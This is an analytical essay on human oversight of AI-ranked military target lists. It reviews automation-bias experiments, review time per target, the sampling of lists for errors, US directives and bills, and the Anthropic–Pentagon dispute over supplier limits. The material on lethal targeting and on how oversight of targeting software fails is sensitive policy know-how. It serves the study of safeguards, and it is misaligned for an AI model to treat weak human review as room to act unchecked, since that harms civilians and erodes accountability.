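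*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which machine advice had no significant effect on decisions to shoot. In 2024 the researchers showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a person approaching Australian soldiers and asked them whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct or incorrect label that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and others had no label. After the labels made no significant difference to the first 54 officers' decisions, the researchers blurred and darkened the clips for the other 27, but the labels still made no significant difference.

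Neither the right labels nor the wrong ones measurably changed the trainees' accuracy, although there was plenty of room for improvement. In the clear clips, the researchers' model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when a figure in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent when he held an oddly shaped camera. Most trainees would therefore have shot the man with the camera. They remained confident even when they were wrong. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect from the labels.

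Researchers have mostly asked more senior officers about trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. Trust fell to 0.47 when a system caused the highest number of civilian deaths. These officers are much closer than cadets to the people who would run a targeting operation, but their trust ratings can't show whether they would notice a wrong address.

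Working with a machine for longer has had mixed effects. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then were asked to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. About half (30 cadets) moved towards the adviser's recommendation, whether the adviser was a robot or a human, and 28 of them moved again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. The task had no right answer, so the study is evidence of how advice sways judgements about acceptable casualties, not of how well people catch errors.

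Some of the difference between these results may come from how much people could see for themselves.

| Participants | What they could check | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| University and online volunteers (Holbrook and colleagues) | Their memory of a brief flash | Reversed 58–67% of answers it disputed |
| Young members of the public (Kahn and colleagues) | A picture, for a few seconds | Misled them in about 18% of rounds when wrong |
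| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | The same picture | Misled them in about 8% of rounds when wrong |
| Australian trainee officers (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) | A video clip | No significant effect |

The comparison is rough because the people, tasks and measures all differ. If it holds, a reviewer who sees only the software's summary of a target is in much the same position as Holbrook's volunteers, while one who opens a recent satellite picture is closer to the cadets.

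All these experiments also showed people the machine's suggestion. None tested whether reviewers notice what the software left out, such as a clinic next to the target or a better target that never made the list. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, software can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice. People are probably worse at catching omissions than bad suggestions, because they have nothing on the screen to disagree with.

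### Patriot and Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automatic tracking and in the equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Human failures also contributed, and established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings.

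Part of the explanation may be that trained crews trusted the machine because they had only seconds to act. But if the organisation's normal practice favours the automatic setting, a crew can follow the machine without particularly trusting it. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction about targeting software, where commanders might use written procedures to instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual reviewers to be sceptical would do little to counter such procedures.

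In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Neither case gives an error rate, because nobody has counted how often crews were right to trust or overrule their equipment.

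Software can also improve decisions by finding evidence that people would never have reached. American officers told the Wall Street Journal that analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence their forces typically collect, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*. Some of the rest presumably shows that a proposed target is a mistake. But Lushenko cites research by Vaccaro and colleagues which found that people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

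### Eighty-six seconds per target

One official who approved all of the roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, without a break, would have had 86 seconds for each. That is long enough to read a summary and glance at a picture, but not to question an analyst or order a new image.

At twenty minutes per target, reviewing the same list takes 333 hours. Finishing in a day would require about 14 reviewers on duty at all times, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. The Decoder reports that in exercises, an American army corps using Palantir's software matched the best targeting operation of the Iraq war with 20 people; the original needed more than 2,000. A proper review would therefore take about twice as many people as the unit that produced the list. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown University researcher who made the comparison, said that safeguards against over-reliance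 are "underinvested in now".

A commander could reduce the work by sorting the list. If reviewers spent twenty minutes on each of 100 targets and two minutes on each of the other 900, the total would fall to about 63 hours, which three reviewers on duty could manage in a day. But this works only if the commander chooses the right 100. At Minab, sorting by the age of the intelligence would have worked better than sorting by expected civilian deaths.

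None of these experiments shows how many more errors a reviewer would catch in twenty minutes than in 86 seconds.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

One popular suggestion is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Holbrook's volunteers did this and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. The cadets also did it, and they seldom followed wrong advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so committing first may have helped in both, but it is clearly not enough when people have no evidence of their own. Holbrook and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced over-reliance on AI. The task was planning healthy meals, so the result may not carry over to air strikes.

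Telling people how reliable a machine is has not always changed how readily they follow it. People still followed the robot after it gave a general warning that it could make mistakes. But the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. A comparable group from the public showed no such difference. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not make them more accurate, because the experimenters had assigned the descriptions at random and "well-tested" advisers were wrong just as often. A confidence score helps only if it is lower when the machine is more likely to be wrong. None of these experiments tested a separate score for each target.

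Explanations seem to make people more willing to use a system, as they did in the Israeli experiments, but that is an improvement only if the system is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push users to verify the output independently. It also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a targeting system, a link to the dated source image would probably be safer than a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

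The case for training rests mainly on the cadets' results, but the cadets differed from the public in selection, nationality and military experience as well as in what they had studied. They also took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more common. Once the analysis separated cadets from the public, knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so something else about West Point may explain the gap. The nine-country survey also suggests that a little knowledge can make over-trust worse, which is a reason to be wary of a one-day course.

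Planting known errors in a target list is the only remedy here that none of these experiments tried. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, supports the idea indirectly. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each target sees 30 in a ten-hour shift. If one target in 100 is wrong, she will see a mistake about once every three shifts, and if she misses it she may never learn that she did. If a supervisor adds two known errors to each shift and she catches 15 of the 20 over ten shifts, her commander knows that she misses roughly a quarter of such errors. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to make sure they were all removed before the list reached a crew.

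## Which lessons carry over to AI-ranked targets?

Nobody can review 1,000 targets as closely as Stimson reviewed four cities. But an official can decide the few settings that a ranked list depends on: what kinds of target the software looks for, how high an entry must score, and how many entries go forward each day. That means making only a handful of decisions, as Stimson and Truman did in 1945.

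Understanding what the settings mean is harder. Stimson could picture Kyoto, but a minister can't interpret a cut-off of 0.8 without being told how many of the people who score above it are probably not fighters. In the invented territory with 30,000 fighters, the choice was between lists on which 5, 26 or 50 per cent of the people were not fighters. A minister can make that choice as well as anyone if staff present it in those terms.

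### Do the old conditions survive?

Officers obeyed more reliably when everyone could see a violation. Bomb damage doesn't show what score threshold was used to select a target, and one Israeli officer said that his side used a lower threshold on days when it was short of targets. Software could make such changes easier to trace than they were on paper, because it can log every setting with the time and the name of the person who changed it, but the log helps only if someone outside the unit reads it. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

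Scores are often hard to explain. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that small changes in the input can substantially change a statistical system's output. He also warned, according to Military Times, that investigators may be unable to reconstruct a recommendation afterwards. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know why a particular person got a certain score, but it matters less for civilian control, because an official can find out who set the cut-off and how often the names above it are wrong without understanding any single score.

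Independent information is more important than before, and it is easier to think one has it when one doesn't. If twenty of Maven's data feeds identify a building from the same old record, an analyst sees twenty sources that agree but has only one. Officials have also relied on rival officers to tell them what was wrong with a plan. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that ordinary planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check one another. A program that does several of their jobs removes some of the arguments an official might have learned from.

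Governments have more time to review targets than the pace of strikes suggests, at least for buildings. Military staff know about most fixed sites years before a war, so a government that chooses when to start can review them first. There is little time to review a strike on a man whose phone places him in a house for an hour.

An official who objects to a target still needs support from the top as much as before, but now faces a different argument. General Groves could say only that he and his colleagues thought Kyoto was the best target. An officer with an AI ranking can say that the software has been right nine times out of ten, and an official without separate figures on its accuracy will struggle to answer.

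Software also can't act on a political aim unless someone turns it into data or a rule. The War on the Rocks commentary on AI and targeting gives the example of an enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful and the estimated casualties acceptable, but the commander is secretly discussing a ceasefire through a channel that took months to set up. A system that had data only on his record would rank him near the top of the target list.

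British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a separate policy adviser consider whether it should go ahead. Shashank Joshi's short account of the American process mentions a lawyer but no policy adviser. The British arrangement seems better for political judgement, although an adviser with 86 seconds per target could do little more than check for well-known names.

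Follow-up is the condition that software could help most, because a system that recorded its recommendations could compare them with what the bombs hit. It is unclear how much anyone makes this comparison. At the September hearing, Steven Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was collecting data and verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require.

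### Does it matter that a person decides?

The Pentagon's main answer to these concerns is that people make every lethal decision. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas also quotes a Pentagon official who placed responsibility on the human operator and the chain of command, not the software. No public evidence contradicts Hegseth's statement. The rule is worth having because it prevents a commander from blaming the program.

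Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. She also said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

Hegseth and Mysyshyn could both be right, because he was talking about who has the authority and she was talking about whether that person can use it. The Pentagon could answer her by publishing how long officers spend on each target and how often they reject one. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said at the same hearing that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers instead.

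The War on the Rocks commentary argues that armed forces cannot maintain their current form of oversight at this speed and should redesign it. One proposal is to use AI as a "live red team" that tests every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The commentary acknowledges that this would probably require governments to trust the technology more than they are now comfortable doing.

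Others expect software to find errors that people miss. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg, in a report that NDTV carried, that they hoped software would automatically check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and that a person would review any anomaly. Such a check could well have flagged the school at Minab, which was on Google Maps.

The map check is the more convincing of these two ideas because it uses information from outside the military's records, whereas a red-team model that reads the same database as the targeting system would probably accept the same wrong entry. But a map cannot show that a Hamas member has lent his phone to his brother. The check would also produce false alarms. If it flagged 200 of 1,000 targets and each flag took twenty minutes to resolve, staff would need about 67 hours.

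### What works at a thousand targets a day?

Approving every target individually becomes impractical as the number of targets grows. An official who tries it will end up either reading summaries or delaying the war. An official who wants a slower campaign would do better to order one than to rely on that delay. Insisting on reading each file may force everyone else to slow down, but during the Kosovo war NATO kept bombing while targets waited for approval. Individual approval still makes sense for a short list of exceptional targets.

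Excluding whole categories is much easier to scale, since software can check 1,000 entries against a no-strike list almost as easily as ten. But an exclusion protects only what the system recognises. Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen aid convoy in April 2024, according to an article in Just Security. A rule against attacking aid workers would not have been enough on its own to protect it. Exclusions therefore need lists from outside the targeting staff, such as from aid agencies, and somebody has to keep them current.

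A cut-off also applies to any number of names, and the same score can produce different error rates in different conditions. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security. Those figures are old, and the present system is probably much better, but an official who had approved a cut-off in summer would have accepted far more errors in winter without changing it. It would be safer to set a maximum error rate and require staff to adjust the cut-off to meet it. But a strict limit on errors also leaves more real fighters off the list, and some of them will go on to kill people.

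Cumulative ceilings suit software because it can keep a running total of expected civilian deaths, but the estimates can be wrong. Planners presumably expected few or no civilian deaths at the Minab school, so that strike would have added almost nothing to the total. The total should therefore also include deaths that investigators confirm after strikes, even though those figures arrive late.

Brian Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, suggests a related rule based on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. Under his rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend an AI system's use in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. This would give commanders a strong reason to prevent such errors. But an enemy could invent deaths to trigger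 a suspension, and staff might return to slower tools that use the same bad records. People would also fight over what counts as credible, since the Pentagon had still not published its findings nine months after Minab.

A limit on pace deals most directly with the shortage of review time. If each reviewer spends twenty minutes on a target and works ten hours a day, each can review 30 targets a day. Ten reviewers would then allow 300 a day, and a commander who wanted more would need more reviewers. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day. Fifteen reviewers could have kept up with that average, but the first day's 1,000 American targets would have required 34. The limit would mostly have spread out the opening attack.

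The opening attack is also when speed is most valuable, because missiles that survive it can be fired back. David Deptula, a retired air force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be so different (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). In such a war, a fixed daily limit could lead to more deaths than it prevented. An exemption for weapons ready to fire would help, but officers would then have a reason to call many other targets urgent. The case for a limit is strongest for buildings that aren't about to be used in an attack.

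### How to check a list without reading all of it

An official can learn a lot about a long list from a random sample. Suppose that 2 per cent of the entries are wrong. The chance that 149 entries drawn at random are all correct is 0.98 to the power of 149, or about 5 per cent, so a sample of that size has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong entry.

The sample size needed depends little on the length of the list. A sample of 149 is enough for a list of 37,000 names, and the same sample from a list of 1,000 is slightly more likely to include an error. Checking 149 entries at twenty minutes each takes about 50 hours, which five people could finish in a day. Checking all 1,000 would take 333 hours.

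The sample has to be larger if errors are rarer or if the checkers miss some of them.

| Entries that are wrong | Sample if checkers recognise every error | Sample if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Each figure gives a 95 per cent chance of recognising at least one error.

If the checkers use the same record that misled the planners, they may miss every error, however many entries they check. They therefore need information from outside the system, such as a new satellite picture, a local map or advice from somebody who knows the town. Checking a person is harder and may require an intercepted conversation about his role, which some Israeli officers insisted on. When checkers can't settle an entry, they should report it as unknown instead of counting it as correct. If 30 of 149 entries were unknown, a minister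 would know that about a fifth of the list depends on evidence nobody can confirm.

If planners choose the entries to be checked, or know which ones will be, they can tidy those folders first. Someone outside the command should draw the sample after the planners have closed the list, and draw a new one whenever the cut-off changes.

If checkers find no errors in a sample of 149 entries, the true error rate is probably below 2 per cent, but that could still mean nearly 20 wrong targets in 1,000 or 740 in 37,000. A sample is also a poor way to find one particular mistake. This one would have had only about a 15 per cent chance of including the Minab school. An official should use the sample to decide whether the list is fit to use, and order separate checks of every entry that is old or close to homes. It would be wise to decide beforehand what happens if an error turns up, because there will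 be strong pressure to explain it away once the aircraft are ready.

Officials could also draw 149 schools and clinics at random from public maps and check how many are on the no-strike list. This would reveal missing entries, which nobody can find by looking only at the target list.

The Pentagon's arrangements for checking AI are thin. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The division that helps staff follow the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. Still, a very small team could do a 50-hour check. It would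 probably have more trouble getting new pictures and permission to see the list.

### What current rules give civilian officials

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force but, as Lyngaas points out, it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Its senior review covers weapon systems, not targets, so officials can use it to stop a weapon that would choose its own targets but not to examine a list that Maven has ranked for a person to approve.

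In April 2026 the military approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reporters who saw it found a new chapter on future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The chapter suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines but provides none. A Joint Staff spokesperson pointed to new material on reducing civilian harm. Only the 2018 edition is public, so outsiders can't judge how these parts fit together.

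President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI and national security, on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No public report of the update seems to have appeared by the start of December, and Military Times still cited the 2023 version when it covered the September hearing. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or, as with the April doctrine, finished the work without announcing it.

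Congress could do more through the defence bill for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in or end a system's use of force. It would also create a record of failures and train staff to question or override a system's recommendations. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports target development, planning and the choice of weapons. Clark said this would be a "big change".

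The House provision would do more for control over target lists, because it covers the stage when the lists are drawn up. Bill Bender, a retired air force general, supports oversight by Congress but worries that restrictions won't loosen quickly enough as the technology improves. His concern is reasonable for detailed rules in a law, but less serious for a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Just Security's analysis found that none of the proposals dealt with the pace and scale of strikes, and that none of the Senate bills systematically required an assessment of civilian harm specific to AI.

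The bill's future is uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a final text in November, when Democrats had just won both chambers for the next Congress. The 2026 defence act already gave Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them, as Lawfare explains, but that again concerns weapons rather than target lists.

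International talks have the same gap. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 had pressed for binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and rules need every member state's agreement. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the conference settled on two more years of work on proposals that may be voluntary. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. A treaty limited to such weapons would therefore not have covered Lavender or Maven as their users describe them.

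An American defence secretary can already exclude categories of target and set thresholds for higher approval, whether a person or a program proposed the target. The published rules do not prevent the secretary from also setting a maximum error rate, limiting the number of new targets each day or ordering checks on a sample of targets.

### Should the supplier set limits?

In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic wanted in its contract. When the company objected, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth called him an "ideological lunatic", and by May the two sides were in a legal dispute.

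In his June memorandum, Trump took the government's side and told agencies to make sure that no company could block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this requirement as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

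The government has a good argument that its software suppliers should not overrule it. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive, and a supplier that changed its mind during a campaign could endanger crews who relied on its product. Under Feaver and Kohn's "right to be wrong," officers may not overrule elected leaders, and it is hard to see why a contractor should have more say than a general. A company may also not know how a customer uses its software on classified networks.

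Anthropic's main argument is that a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails. Few people object when a manufacturer refuses to certify a product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic's condition was also more specific than the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" judgement.

A supplier's refusal works much like an ally's refusal to let bombers use its airfields, because the government can often go elsewhere. The Pentagon had OpenAI as an alternative, and a Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war. A supplier's limit will hold only if its competitors set the same limit or switching takes too long.

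The disputed limit, Amodei's condition that humans make the final decision, would not have changed target lists much. A model that ranks 1,000 targets meets that condition as long as officers approve them, however little time the officers have. In the published accounts, the two sides were not arguing about cut-offs, ceilings on deaths or the pace of strikes.

Governments should set the limits on what their forces attack. Suppliers should tell them plainly how often their products fail, and should remain free not to sell. But a government's claim to decide is much less persuasive when no civilian official has set a limit, which leaves the decision to whichever officer adjusts the software.
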